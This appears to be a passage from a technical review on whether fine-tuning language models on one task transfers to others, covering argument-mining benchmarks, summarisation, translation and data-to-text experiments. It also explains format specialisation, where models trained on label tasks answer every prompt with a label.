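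Much of Mistral's large gain probably came from learning how to answer. Its starting score of 0.522 is about what random guessing would achieve on two balanced labels, and the evaluation assigned a random label when the output contained none. With four solved examples in the prompt, the same model scored 0.815 without any training. Training on other tasks recovered 77% of the remaining gain above that score.

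In **argument rating**, the model grades an argument as low, average or high on a stated aspect of quality. Four of the eight models did better after training on other tasks than after in-task training, by 0.007 to 0.070, while the other four did worse by 0.024 to 0.108.

For two of the four models that improved, the in-task result was easy to beat. Llama-3.1-8b and Qwen3-4b scored 0.377 and 0.381 after in-task training, far below the 0.504 GPT-4.1 scored without fine-tuning. The dataset has only 320 arguments, so the in-task training data contains few distinct texts, however many aspects of each are graded. DeepSeek-R1-32b is a better example of transfer because it scored 0.562 after training on other tasks, which equals the best in-task score of any model.

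Mistral-22b scored 0.343 zero-shot, 0.529 after training on other tasks, and 0.554 after in-task training, so training on other tasks achieved 88% of the in-task gain. The prompt doesn't seem to have held the model back here, since adding four solved examples lowered the score to 0.255. Before training, Mistral-22b gave the middle grade in 83% of cases across the benchmark's two rating tasks. Training on other tasks may have helped by correcting this tendency, but Ajjour and colleagues don't report how often the trained models chose each grade.

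In the argument similarity task, the model classifies two arguments as highly similar, somewhat similar, not similar or on different topics. Every model's score fell, by between 0.028 (DeepSeek-R1-7b) and 0.276 (Mistral-7b). One likely reason is that the boundary between "some" and "high" similarity is a convention of this dataset, much like the boundary between derogation and animosity in the hate speech data.

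The learning rate is another possible reason. Ajjour and colleagues chose it for each model in ten trials on stance classification. After training on other tasks, the four models with the highest rates scored between 0.381 and 0.468 on similarity, and the four with the lowest scored between 0.207 and 0.273. The losses rise almost without exception as the rate falls. Eight models from five families cannot establish a cause, and models that adapt easily may also do best with high rates. But better tuning could reduce the similarity losses a lot. The pattern is weaker in ad hominem detection, where the average loss is 0.016 for the high-rate half and 0.056 for the low-rate half.

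In unit segmentation, the model splits a web text, such as a forum post, into argumentative and non-argumentative spans. A span counts as correct only if it matches the annotators' span exactly. Even models trained on this task scored at most 0.270. Models trained on other tasks scored 0.003 to 0.123 lower, and the average drop was about the same at high and low learning rates (0.060 and 0.054).

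The instruction allows a unit to be a clause, a sentence, several sentences or something in between. A model can therefore identify an argument and still split the text in the wrong places, because only the dataset's own examples show where its annotators drew the boundaries. Training on a mixture that included three other unit segmentation datasets, made from editorials, student essays and court decisions, didn't solve this problem.

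Older models had similar trouble even when they only had to recognise argumentative sentences. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (Feger, Boland and Dietze, 2025) tested four smaller BERT-type language models on 17 English datasets. The models relied, to varying degrees, on content words as shortcuts. For example, a model trained on essays about school uniforms may learn to treat the word "uniform" as a sign of an argument, which would not help it recognise arguments in a court decision.

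**Counterargument generation.** The target data comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. *Neural Argument Generation Augmented with Externally Retrieved Evidence* (Hua and Wang, 2018) paired posts with replies that had more upvotes than downvotes or that had changed the poster's mind. It added passages from Wikipedia and a list of key phrases for the model to use. All eight models scored 0.010 to 0.040 lower on BERTScore after training on other tasks.

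By this metric, a strong general model hardly needs in-task examples. GPT-4.1 scored 0.821 without fine-tuning. Only Mistral-22b beat that after in-task training, with 0.825, and no model trained on other tasks scored above 0.791.

Training on the other tasks may even have harmed performance on counterarguments. Across all ten generation tasks, Mistral-22b's average zero-shot score was 0.834 and GPT-4.1's was 0.849. If Mistral trailed GPT-4.1 by the same 0.015 on counterarguments, it would have scored about 0.806 before training, more than the 0.791 it scored after training on other tasks. This estimate is rough because the paper gives no zero-shot scores for the open-weight models on this task. Still, the recovered share could be negative here, so the loss relative to in-task training shouldn't be read as a partial success.

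### Human ratings of the counterarguments

Ajjour and colleagues also had people rate counterarguments to 50 posts. For each post, four models each wrote one counterargument after in-task training and one after training on other tasks, making 400 in total. Three annotators, from the United States, Canada and India, rated each text from 1 to 5 on whether it is an argument, whether it opposes the post, and whether it covers the supplied passages and key phrases. The table again gives the in-task result first.

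| Model | Argumentativeness | Countering | Relevance | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-22b | 3.487 / 2.680 | 3.493 / 2.807 | 2.670 / 2.220 | 0.825 / 0.791 |
| Qwen3-32b | 3.227 / 2.513 | 3.187 / 2.740 | 2.647 / 2.087 | 0.821 / 0.781 |
| Mistral-7b | 3.120 / 2.460 | 3.120 / 2.753 | 2.533 / 2.020 | 0.821 / 0.784 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE-7.6b | 2.253 / 2.127 | 2.473 / 2.433 | 1.980 / 2.027 | 0.791 / 0.781 |

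On the argumentativeness scale, 2 means "rather not argumentative", 3 "partially" and 4 "largely". Mistral-22b therefore fell from about halfway between "partially" and "largely" to somewhat below "partially". Qwen3-32b and Mistral-7b fell almost as much.

Phi's ratings barely changed. Its average relevance rating rose by 0.047, which is probably noise, since it amounts to only seven points in total across 150 ratings. Phi's in-task ratings were already so low that they had little room to fall. Ajjour and colleagues describe the four models as the best on this task, but Phi had the lowest in-task BERTScore of all eight models.

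Argumentativeness fell more than countering in all four models. The annotation instructions define an argument as a viewpoint with a reason, so a reply that flatly contradicts the post can do well on countering and badly on argumentativeness. Most of the other generation tasks require a short output, such as a claim, a summary or the unstated assumption that links a reason to a conclusion. Models trained on them may have learned to answer in a sentence or two without giving reasons, but the paper doesn't report output lengths.

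The relevance ratings are harder to interpret because the supplied material is sometimes irrelevant to the post. In the example from Ajjour and colleagues, the post says that quoting a constitutional amendment doesn't settle what the law ought to be. The supplied passages are about self-deception, the Catholic Church's view of heretics, and Sartre's concept of bad faith. An excellent reply would ignore these passages and so get a low relevance rating.

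The ratings support the claim that in-task training produces better counterarguments than training on other tasks, at least for three of the four models. They can't be used to judge whether either kind of training improved on the untrained models, because no one rated the untrained models' replies. No one rated replies by GPT-4.1 or the original Reddit users either.

### Why a small drop in BERTScore can hide a large one in quality

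Mistral-22b's BERTScore fell by 0.034, or about 4%, while its argumentativeness fell by 0.807 on a scale that spans four points. Part of the discrepancy is due to BERTScore's narrow range. All sixteen results for the fine-tuned models on this task lie between 0.777 and 0.825, so a drop of 0.034 covers about 70% of that range.

In its usual form, the metric also gives every token the same weight. Suppose changing three tokens in a 200-token reply makes it agree with the post instead of arguing against it, and the similarity of each changed token to its best match falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Human readers would notice the change, but the average similarity would fall by only 3 × 0.4 / 200 = 0.006. Most of the reply's words would still match the reference, because replies to the same post share much of their vocabulary.

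There are also many good ways to disagree with a post. In the political part of the data, each post has an average of 9.4 suitable replies of about 161 words each. A model can lose points for a good argument that isn't in the reference and gain points by copying the forum's tone.

Models with the same BERTScore can still differ in quality. Phi after in-task training and Mistral-22b after training on other tasks both scored 0.791, but the annotators rated Mistral 0.43 higher for argumentativeness and 0.33 higher for countering. When training on other tasks replaced in-task training, BERTScore and the human ratings moved in the same direction for each model. The three models that lost 0.034 or more in BERTScore also lost a lot in the human ratings, and Phi lost little in either.

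### Does judging transfer better than extracting or generating?

Argument similarity doesn't fit this explanation well. The task is to judge how alike two arguments are and choose one of four labels, but its average loss (0.154) was the largest of the four targets scored by macro F1. Ajjour and colleagues group it under the skill of identifying perspectives. Only one target was drawn at random for each skill, so a different draw could have produced a different ranking.

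The choice of source tasks may also explain the differences among the classification targets. For argument rating, the mixture included a second dataset in which models grade arguments on named aspects of quality. For ad hominem detection, it included two tasks on identifying fallacies and two more built from the same collection of ChangeMyView posts. No task was as closely related to argument similarity. The nearest was probably deciding whether a short key point summarises an argument, which has only two labels. The hate speech experiments showed the same pattern, with much better transfer when an equivalent task remained in training.

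The other two targets showed losses even though the training mixture included closely related tasks. Unit segmentation had three, and the other target had a counterargument dataset that Hua and Wang published with a colleague a year later. On these two tasks, the conventions of the individual dataset may matter more than general skill, or the training may not have suited the form of the output.

The results for training on other tasks may partly reflect how the models were tuned. For these runs, Ajjour and colleagues chose the learning rate and early-stopping threshold on stance classification, where the answer is a single word, "pro" or "con". Those settings may work poorly for writing a 161-word reply or copying out a document span by span. For in-task training, they tuned on the target task's own validation data. This difference puts training on other tasks at a disadvantage on every target,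 but probably a bigger one on segmentation and generation.

An earlier experiment by an overlapping team found a different order. In *ArgInstruct*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and colleagues (2025) collected 105 argumentation tasks, held out 21, and removed all nine datasets behind the held-out tasks from training. This is stricter than *ArgBench*, which kept tasks from the ad hominem dataset in the training mixture. Stahl and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model, on general instructions and then on about 52,000 argumentation examples, half from existing datasets and half written by another language model. The table compares the result with the best published specialists on three held-out tasks.

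| Held-out task | Metric | ArgInstruct | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting relations between parts of an argument | F1, higher is better | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Rating argument quality | Mean absolute error, lower is better | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Summarising debate arguments | ROUGE-L, higher is better | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Extraction was again far behind its specialist, but generation came within 0.01 of its own, and the error in judging quality was almost twice the specialist's. The specialists are different models, usually trained on much more in-task data, so these gaps do not reflect the task alone. Summarisation may also be an unusually easy case, because the summaries in this dataset are extractive (made up of passages from the input), and a model can produce one without learning a new style of writing.

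Stahl and colleagues found that argumentation training raised the average F1 from 0.50 to 0.65 and ROUGE-L from 0.24 to 0.31 across all the held-out tasks. On numerical rating tasks, it reduced the scaled error only from 2.1 to 1.9. Always guessing the average rating would give an error of about 1, and none of the models they compared got that low. The three-way grades in *ArgBench* are easier to predict, but even there in-task training did not produce high scores. So argument rating probably looks transferable in *ArgBench* partly because the models learned so little from the target task's own data.

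*Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction* (2022), a study of smaller models, also offers little evidence that quality judgements transfer especially well. It tested transfer between identifying arguments, detecting evidence and rating quality. Transfer usually gave somewhat worse performance than training directly on the target task, but it could come close when the tasks were closely related. It worked so well for identifying arguments that the researchers suspected this was the easiest of the three tasks.

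Training that includes no generation tasks can also improve generation. In *From Atomic to Complex tasks*, Tamine, Kebir and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral and Llama models on 18,900 multiple-choice questions from six basic tasks in argument mining and quality assessment. The trained models did better than the base models on four harder tasks of generating and retrieving arguments. This is compatible with the *ArgBench* results, since a model can improve on its zero-shot baseline and still do far worse than a model trained on the task itself.

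## Do generation tasks need their own examples, or do the scores reward imitation?

Both are true, to degrees that depend on the task. In news summarisation, older fine-tuned models scored higher on ROUGE largely because they copied the style of the reference texts, but readers preferred a prompted model's summaries. In translation, data-to-text and literary writing, in-task training has also done better in evaluations that don't measure overlap with a reference. However, most of these studies compare in-task training with no further training, and only a few include a model trained on something else.

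### Skill or imitation

Suppose in-task training raises a model's summarisation score by 15 points. The model may have learned a skill that other tasks don't teach, such as picking out the decisions from an hour of conversation. Or it may already have been able to summarise, and learned only to imitate the length, phrasing and omissions of the reference summaries.

Overlap metrics heavily reward imitation. ROUGE-1 is usually reported as F1, which combines recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the output, with precision, the share of the output's words that appear in the reference. If the reference has 20 words, a 60-word summary that contains 15 of them has a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.38. A 20-word summary that contains 11 of them scores 0.55. A model can therefore gain 17 points by learning to stop after 20 words, even if it covers less of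 the reference.

People who compare the outputs without seeing the references should prefer the fine-tuned model if in-task examples teach a skill. If the examples teach imitation, people should have no preference, or should prefer the original model when the references are bad. The same holds for an LLM judge, a language model that rates the outputs, provided it isn't given the references. A judge that is given them may just be a more sophisticated measure of similarity.

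A simpler test is to give the model detailed instructions on length, layout and tone. On the imitation reading, a good prompt of this kind should recover most of the gain without any training, while on the skill reading it should recover little. Success would be good evidence for imitation, but the cause may still be style if the prompt fails, because many habits of style are easy to copy from examples and hard to put into words.

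Another useful check is to score the outputs against references by different writers, since a gain that comes from skill rather than borrowed style should remain. In Yang and colleagues' summarisation test, the gain from training on XSum disappeared when the references changed in this way.

### Summaries and action items in customer support

In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) compared zero-shot and fine-tuned versions of thirteen instruction-tuned models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on eight customer-support datasets. Four datasets were public and four were built from call transcripts at Dialpad, the business communications company where the three work. They trained more than 200 checkpoints (saved versions of a model).

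The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for four of the tasks, first zero-shot and then after in-task training. In-task training here means updating all the weights on one task. Action items are the jobs left to do after a call. The score marked ≈ is calculated from the model's average over four tasks.

| Model | Dialogue summaries | Meeting summaries | Action items | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
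| Qwen3-0.6B | 36.2 / 47.8 | 33.3 / 62.7 | 31.2 / 54.0 | 28.8 / 37.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.6 / 48.4 | 46.7 / 64.8 | 40.9 / 61.1 | 44.8 / 37.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.7 / 52.3 | 47.7 / 67.1 | 40.0 / 64.6 | 47.5 / 37.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2 / 53.0 | ≈51.7 / 67.6 | 48.1 / 64.9 | 49.0 / 39.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.0 / 53.0 | 52.4 / 67.1 | 49.2 / 61.3 | 47.8 / 39.4 |

The dialogue summary results suggest that the scores reward imitation. The zero-shot score hardly changes with model size, from 36.2 at 0.6 billion parameters to 37.0 at 9 billion. The larger model almost certainly summarises a chat better than the smaller one, so the score must depend heavily on something other than summary quality. The prompt is a likely cause of the flat scores, because it asks for a summary in a structured record but doesn't say how long the summary should be. After in-task training, even the smallest model scored well above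 every untrained model in the table.

The meeting prompts were more specific. They asked for a "very short", "short", "long" or "descriptive" summary and named a format, such as bullet points. On this task the zero-shot scores did rise with model size, as one would expect of a skill. In-task training still added about 15 points for the two largest models in the table. So it still helps when the prompt gives a rough length, although "short" doesn't specify how many sentences the company wants.

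Laskar and colleagues also report Qwen3-8B's average BERTScore on the generation tasks and its average rating by Gemini-3-Flash on a scale from 1 to 5. On the company's tasks, in-task training raised the average rating from 3.51 to 4.38 and BERTScore from 87.6 to 93.3. On the public tasks, the rating rose from 3.92 to 4.11 and BERTScore from 86.2 to 89.9.

Word overlap is unlikely to explain a rise of 0.87 on a scale that spans four points, so the model probably learned something useful about the company's tasks. What it learned could still be a convention, such as what Dialpad counts as an action item. The paper doesn't say whether the judge saw the reference answers, and no people rated the outputs.

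#### When the references change

In question answering, where models answered from supplied help articles and cited their evidence, in-task training lowered the score of every model in the table except the smallest. Qwen3-8B fell from 49.0 to 39.6. The 200 training examples were simulated, but experts wrote the 200 test examples, and the two sets differ in document length, formatting and citation style.

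The trained models all score between 37.2 and 39.6, while the untrained models range from 28.8 to 49.0. Scores would converge like this if training had taught every model to write the same kind of simulated answer, whatever its ability. Overfitting to only 200 examples could also have lowered scores. LoRA, which changes the model less, reduced Qwen3-8B's drop in score to 3.2 points. Either way, examples labelled with the right task were worse than no examples, because they showed the wrong kind of answer.

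#### One generation task in place of another

Laskar and colleagues also tested each specialist, a model trained on one task, on the other tasks. This gives a small cross-task experiment with Qwen3.5-9B. The action-items specialist scored 57.1 on meeting summaries, compared with 52.4 zero-shot and 67.1 after in-task training:

R = (57.1 − 52.4) / (67.1 − 52.4) = 0.32

In the other direction, the meeting-summary specialist scored 48.3 on action items, slightly below the zero-shot score of 49.2. In-task training reached 61.3, so R is −0.07. If we use the LoRA specialists' in-task scores instead, R is 0.31 in the first direction and −0.06 in this one.

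Training on action items helped with summaries, but training on summaries did not help with action items, even though both tasks start from the company's call transcripts and familiarity with the texts should help in both directions. The form of the output may explain this. A summary of a call naturally mentions the jobs still to be done, so practice at finding them is useful. A list of action items has to leave out everything else, which a model trained to write summaries has learned to include. The loss of 0.9 points could also be chance, since it comes from one model and 646 test examples.

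Training on a less similar generation task did much more harm. A Qwen3-8B specialist trained to respond to users, by answering, asking a follow-up question or calling a tool, scored 14.4 on dialogue summaries, down from 38.2 zero-shot. Specialists trained only to output labels can do even worse at writing. Each of these specialists was trained on a single task, and a broad mixture might transfer better.

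#### Mixing the specialist with the original model

Some of the harm is easy to undo. Laskar and colleagues averaged each specialist's weights with those of the model it came from:

merged weights = α × specialist + (1 − α) × original

At α = 0.5, the average score on other tasks rose for all five tested models, by 2.0 to 16.3 points. For models with at least 4 billion parameters, the average score on the specialist's own task fell by at most 2.6 points and sometimes rose. The smallest model lost more, dropping 9.6 points on the company's tasks.

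They varied α in more detail for a Qwen3.5-9B specialist that sorts calls by outcome. At α = 0.2, the merged model scored 77.8 on the specialist's own task, compared with 84.4 before merging. Its score on meeting summaries rose from 3.5 before merging to 53.8, barely above the zero-shot score of 52.4 and far below the 67.1 from in-task training. Merging therefore restored the original ability to summarise without adding much to it. On action items, the merged model scored 46.7, a little below zero-shot.

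Merging several specialists with each other, in the hope of combining their skills, didn't match training one model on all the tasks together.

### How human raters changed the picture in news summarisation

Researchers suspected that scores reward imitation before these experiments. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared an instruction-tuned GPT-3 with T0 and with BRIO, a much smaller model fine-tuned on the relevant dataset. GPT-3 received only the article and a request for a summary of a given number of sentences. For each of 100 recent CNN articles and 100 recent BBC articles, three people chose the best and worst summaries.

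A majority of the three raters put GPT-3's summary among the best for 58% of the CNN articles and BRIO's for 36%. For the BBC articles, the figures were 57% and 20%. But on the standard XSum test set, which also consists of BBC articles, GPT-3 scored lower than BRIO on both ROUGE-L (20.6 against 41.0) and BERTScore (0.869 against 0.901). Preferences varied considerably, and all three raters agreed that GPT-3's summary was the best for fewer than 30% of the articles.

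The XSum references help explain the contradiction. XSum's creators built the dataset cheaply by using the first sentence of each BBC article as the summary and removing it from the article. That sentence often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the article, so a model trained on these pairs learns to add facts that aren't in its input. When BRIO received complete articles, about 30% of its outputs were obviously broken. One read, in full, "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". Goyal and colleagues replaced such outputs with better ones where they could, but BRIO still lost.

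T0's training data included three of the four summarisation datasets in the automatic evaluation, and on those three it beat GPT-3 by between 4 and 15 ROUGE-L points. On Newsroom, the fourth, whose references it hadn't seen in training, T0 scored 21.4 and GPT-3 scored 22.2. Four datasets are few, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with a general skill at summarising news.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had people rate the reference summaries and summaries from ten language models and two fine-tuned models. The table shows some of their results on XSum. Faithfulness is the share of summaries that the article supports, and the other two ratings run from 1 to 5.

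| Source of the summary | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, instruction only | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| The same model with five references in the prompt | 0.77 | 4.83 | 4.33 |
| BRIO, fine-tuned | 0.58 | 4.68 | 3.89 |
| Pegasus, fine-tuned | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| Reference summaries | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |

The references scored lowest on all three measures. Showing GPT-3 five of them cut its faithfulness from 0.97 to 0.77. The fine-tuned models, which had learned from far more references, were even less faithful, but they were more coherent than GPT-3 given no examples. On CNN/Daily Mail, where the references were better (0.84 for faithfulness), the fine-tuned models came much closer to GPT-3 in faithfulness, scoring 0.94 and 0.97 against its 0.99.

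These results are stronger evidence against the references than against in-task training. GPT-3 was also far larger than the fine-tuned models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Goyal and colleagues thought that a model fine-tuned on a large set of good summaries might well beat GPT-3, and Zhang and colleagues warned that poor references may lead researchers to underestimate fine-tuning.

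To get better reference summaries, the researchers hired freelance writers to summarise 100 of the articles. Raters judged GPT-3's summaries and the freelancers' about equal overall, but individual raters consistently preferred one or the other. Some apparent differences in quality therefore reflect raters' taste.

### Are the references worth imitating?

If good references are better than what a prompted model writes, then learning to imitate them is a real improvement, and the two readings partly overlap. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse et al., 2026) compared human summaries with those of five leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The source material was Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded talks and EU laws, all harder than short news stories. Raters ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66%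 to 90% of cases. They found the human summaries more informative and more faithful, but those of GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent.

Liu and colleagues then varied the prompt on 120 documents. With a one-sentence instruction, people preferred the human summary for informativeness in 75% of comparisons and for faithfulness in 74%. A detailed prompt with guidance on the subject, quality criteria and format reduced these shares only to 71% for informativeness and to 68% for faithfulness. Asking the models to list the main claims before writing helped a little more, reducing them to 66% and 65%.

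Knowing each dataset's conventions doesn't explain the human advantage either. Liu and colleagues gave 81 new writers the same detailed prompt as the models, and the writers' lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset. The writers had up to two hours per document and could consult outside sources, which may account for some of the difference.

*References Matter* (2025) reports the opposite result. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated summaries of 48 documents of various kinds, and the language models' summaries typically scored higher than the human references. The two studies used different documents, models and raters, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results. Neither study included a model fine-tuned on the references, so the results show how much room there is for improvement but not whether in-task training would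 achieve it.

In medicine, in-task training has sometimes improved generation scores only slightly. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Mistral on 4,500 short summaries of hospital discharge notes. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose from 4.11 to 4.21 for Llama 3 and from 3.93 to 3.98 for Mistral. On a simple classification task, by contrast, Llama 3's F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.98 with only 300 training examples.

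Even the small gain in summarisation is doubtful evidence of skill, because GPT-4 both wrote the reference summaries and rated the outputs. Savage and colleagues raised the scores further, to 4.34 and 4.08, by also training the models to prefer GPT-4's summaries to Llama 2's. This too makes the models write more like GPT-4, which rates their outputs.

*Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) covers the harder task of writing the discharge summary itself. Even ROUGE hardly changed after fine-tuning, with ROUGE-1 rising by 0.74% for Mistral-7B and falling by 0.17% for Llama. The researchers attribute this to constraints on the models' input and output, and learning to imitate example summaries doesn't help if a model can't take in enough of the patient's record.

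### Where in-task training still wins

Human raters generally preferred the in-task models' counterarguments in *ArgBench*, and evidence of this kind also exists for several other sorts of text.

#### Literary style

In literary writing, imitation can be the task itself. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked three AI models and writers who had or were studying for creative-writing degrees to write up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author. Readers compared a human and an AI excerpt without knowing which was which. In one condition, the models had detailed instructions and examples in the prompt. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

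The table gives odds ratios. A value above 1 means readers favoured the AI excerpt, and a value below 1 means they favoured the human one.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |

Detailed instructions with examples therefore did not match the results of training, at least for the trained writers. The gain was larger for style than for quality, which suggests that the model mostly learned style. But readers also thought the writing was better, perhaps because fine-tuning removed habits they disliked, such as clichés. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of those from the fine-tuned models.

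The amount of training text made no visible difference to how often readers preferred the result. The comparison with prompting is imperfect because the prompted condition pooled ChatGPT with Claude and Gemini. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar reversal. Expert judges preferred the human text for quality in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted models, and fine-tuning lowered this by 44.9 percentage points.

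#### Meeting tasks at Zoom

In *TCIA*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) separate learning a task from learning its layout. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four of Zoom's internal summarisation and extraction tasks, together with a general collection of instructions. Human annotators supplied the correct answers for some tasks, and an LLM judge scored the others. With one fixed instruction per task, the model scored 5.5% higher on average than a Llama of the same size trained only on the general collection. Since that collection covers many kinds of task, this comparison is close to a direct test of what in-task data adds to a broad mixture.

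When Ma and colleagues asked the fixed-instruction model for a numbered list on one of the tasks, it complied in 0% of cases. It kept to a limit of five bullet points in 29.4%. A version trained on 2,000 varied instructions per task complied with these requests in 99.2% and 87.6% of cases, and its average score on the four tasks was 8.7% higher. So the fixed-instruction model had learned one layout too firmly for a prompt to change, but this rigidity didn't cause its gain, because the more flexible model did better.

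#### Translation

Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes versions of the open-weight Gemma 3 trained for translation, first on example translations and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Professional translators scored the outputs by marking errors and weighting them by severity, so lower scores are better. The 27-billion-parameter version beat the original model in seven of ten language pairs. The largest relative gains were in English to Marathi, where the score fell from 4.7 to 3.1, and English to Italian, where it fell from 2.5 to 1.8.

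The test texts came from a different source than the training data, which was mostly web texts translated by another Google model. The gain therefore can't come from copying the test set's reference translations, which makes it better evidence of skill than a ROUGE score from a matching dataset. The translators found no improvement in the two language pairs that translate into German, and Japanese-to-English translations got worse (from 11.6 to 13.4, where higher is worse) because the model mistranslated more names.

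The results were better on the automatic metric, MetricX, which predicts a translation's error score. Scores improved in all 55 language pairs, including English to German. However, Google had also used MetricX as one of the rewards in training, so the model was trained partly to score well on it.

In-task training can also remove useful abilities in translation. The thesis *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) found that fine-tuning only on texts paired with their translations improved general translation quality but damaged several other abilities that make language models useful translators. Google mixed 30% general instruction data into training to keep its model from adapting too narrowly.

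#### Turning data into text

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) comes closest to testing whether another dataset can replace in-task examples when no reference texts exist. The models had to describe weather data, ice hockey games, mobile phones, health charts and general facts. The researchers trained one set of small models on about 40,000 examples from WebNLG and converted the WebNLG inputs into the file formats of the target data, which reduced the format mismatch.

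Another set of models trained on synthetic examples of the target tasks. A larger model wrote the texts for 100 real inputs per domain and for altered versions of those inputs, such as ones with some fields removed. Two LLM judges then looked for factual and semantic errors in the outputs. At equal size, the models trained on synthetic examples had lower error rates in all five domains than both the WebNLG models and the untrained ones. Song and colleagues also checked how much of the data each text covered and found that the lower error rates didn't come from saying less.

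Overlap with references can't explain this result, because there were no references. The larger model may explain part of it, because the synthetic examples passed on some of its ability and the WebNLG examples did not. But in the main version of the method, the larger model had been fine-tuned only on WebNLG, without any reference texts from the target domains. The small models benefited from target-task examples that nobody had to write by hand.

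## Why can training on one task stop a model from doing another?

Much of the damage that training on one task does to others comes from format specialisation, in which a fine-tuned model answers every prompt in the form of its training answers. This does the most harm when the training answers are short labels and the target task needs free text. In a 2024 experiment, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on classification lowered its score on generation tasks by 61%. Some of the lost ability is still in the model, because a different prompt or training procedure can bring it back.

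### How a label becomes the answer to everything

A model learning to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with "True" and "False" as the only answers, might initially give "True" a probability of 0.001 as its first token. Each training step raises the logit (the raw score behind the probability) of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's current probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. An example with the answer "True" therefore raises the logit of "True" in proportion to 0.999, while an example with the answer "False" lowers it in proportion to only 0.001. As a result, both labels become more likely, almost regardless of what the sentences say. Once each has a probability near 0.5, the increases and decreases cancel out, and the model can improve further only by using the content of the sentences.

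Training on one task affects other prompts because all prompts pass through the same weights. In the last layer, the logit of "True" is w · h, where h is the vector that the model computes from the prompt and w is a vector of weights for that token. A training step on an example labeled "True" adds η(1 − p)h to w, where η is the learning rate and p is the probability the model gave "True". On a different prompt with the vector h′, the logit of "True" then rises by η(1 − p)(h · h′), so it rises most on prompts that produce similar vectors. This calculation leaves out changes in the other layers. If many such steps raise the logit by 10 relative to the other tokens, a model that used to start 0.1% of its summaries with "True" will start 96% of them that way. The model has also learned to stop after a label, so it outputs only that word instead of a summary.

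Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, described this effect in mT5, a 13-billion-parameter multilingual model from Google. They trained it on RTE, a dataset of sentence pairs with the labels "True" and "False". After 300 steps, 90% of its answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False", even though each prompt included an example trivia question with its answer. After 500 steps, more than 99% of its English-to-German translations were also "True" or "False". When they asked for a summary of an article about Lewis Hamilton winning the Italian Grand Prix, the model answered "True".

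They also tested whether the model learns the format first. They shuffled the labels in a copy of the dataset, which left nothing to learn except that the answer is one of two words. At the first step, the real and shuffled data pushed the weights in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1. After 400 steps, the similarity fell to about 0.2.

Format here also includes length, language, punctuation and style, so generation tasks have formats too. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) describes format specialisation as a form of forgetting that often starts early and may leave deeper knowledge intact. A model that answers in the wrong format can therefore score zero on a task it could still do.

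### From classification to generation and back

Yang and colleagues found a similar failure in Llama-2-7b. They trained the model on 2,000 examples of one of five tasks and tested it on the others. After training on sentiment, paraphrase detection or inference, the model had a ROUGE-L score of almost zero on summarisation and question writing. It mostly wrote labels, even though the prompts included solved examples of the new task.

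Generation training did much less harm to classification. Training on XSum summaries even considerably raised accuracy on inference, whereas training on Amazon reviews, another classification task, lowered it. Between the two generation tasks, training on question writing hurt summarisation, but training on summarisation had little effect on question writing.

This is almost the reverse of the results on unfamiliar datasets for the same task, where classification training generally carried over and generation training did not. Learning to answer from a fixed set of labels may explain both results. It helps on a new paraphrase dataset, where the right answers are still "yes" and "no", but it is useless for writing a summary.

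The failure depended partly on the wording of the prompt. Every original prompt began with three hash signs and the word "Input", and the sentiment and summary prompts differed only in their last word. Yang and colleagues then tried prompts with different openings, such as a polite request to read a text and summarise it. The model trained on Amazon reviews produced summaries again, so it hadn't lost that ability. It still failed at question writing, which means either the new prompt wasn't different enough or the training had done more than teach the model to respond to a familiar opening with a label.

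The two directions differ partly because the tasks were scored differently. For classification, Yang and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels and took the highest. A model trained on summaries might have answered a sentiment question with a whole sentence, but its prediction depended only on whether "positive" was more probable than "negative". Format specialisation therefore can't directly lower the classification score. In the generation tests, the model had to write its own answer, and any stray label lowered its score.

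Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, adapted these datasets for two newer models, Llama3-8B and OLMo-1B. They measured the damage by the mean ratio of change, which averages the relative change in score over the test datasets:

mean ratio of change = average of (score after − score before) / score before

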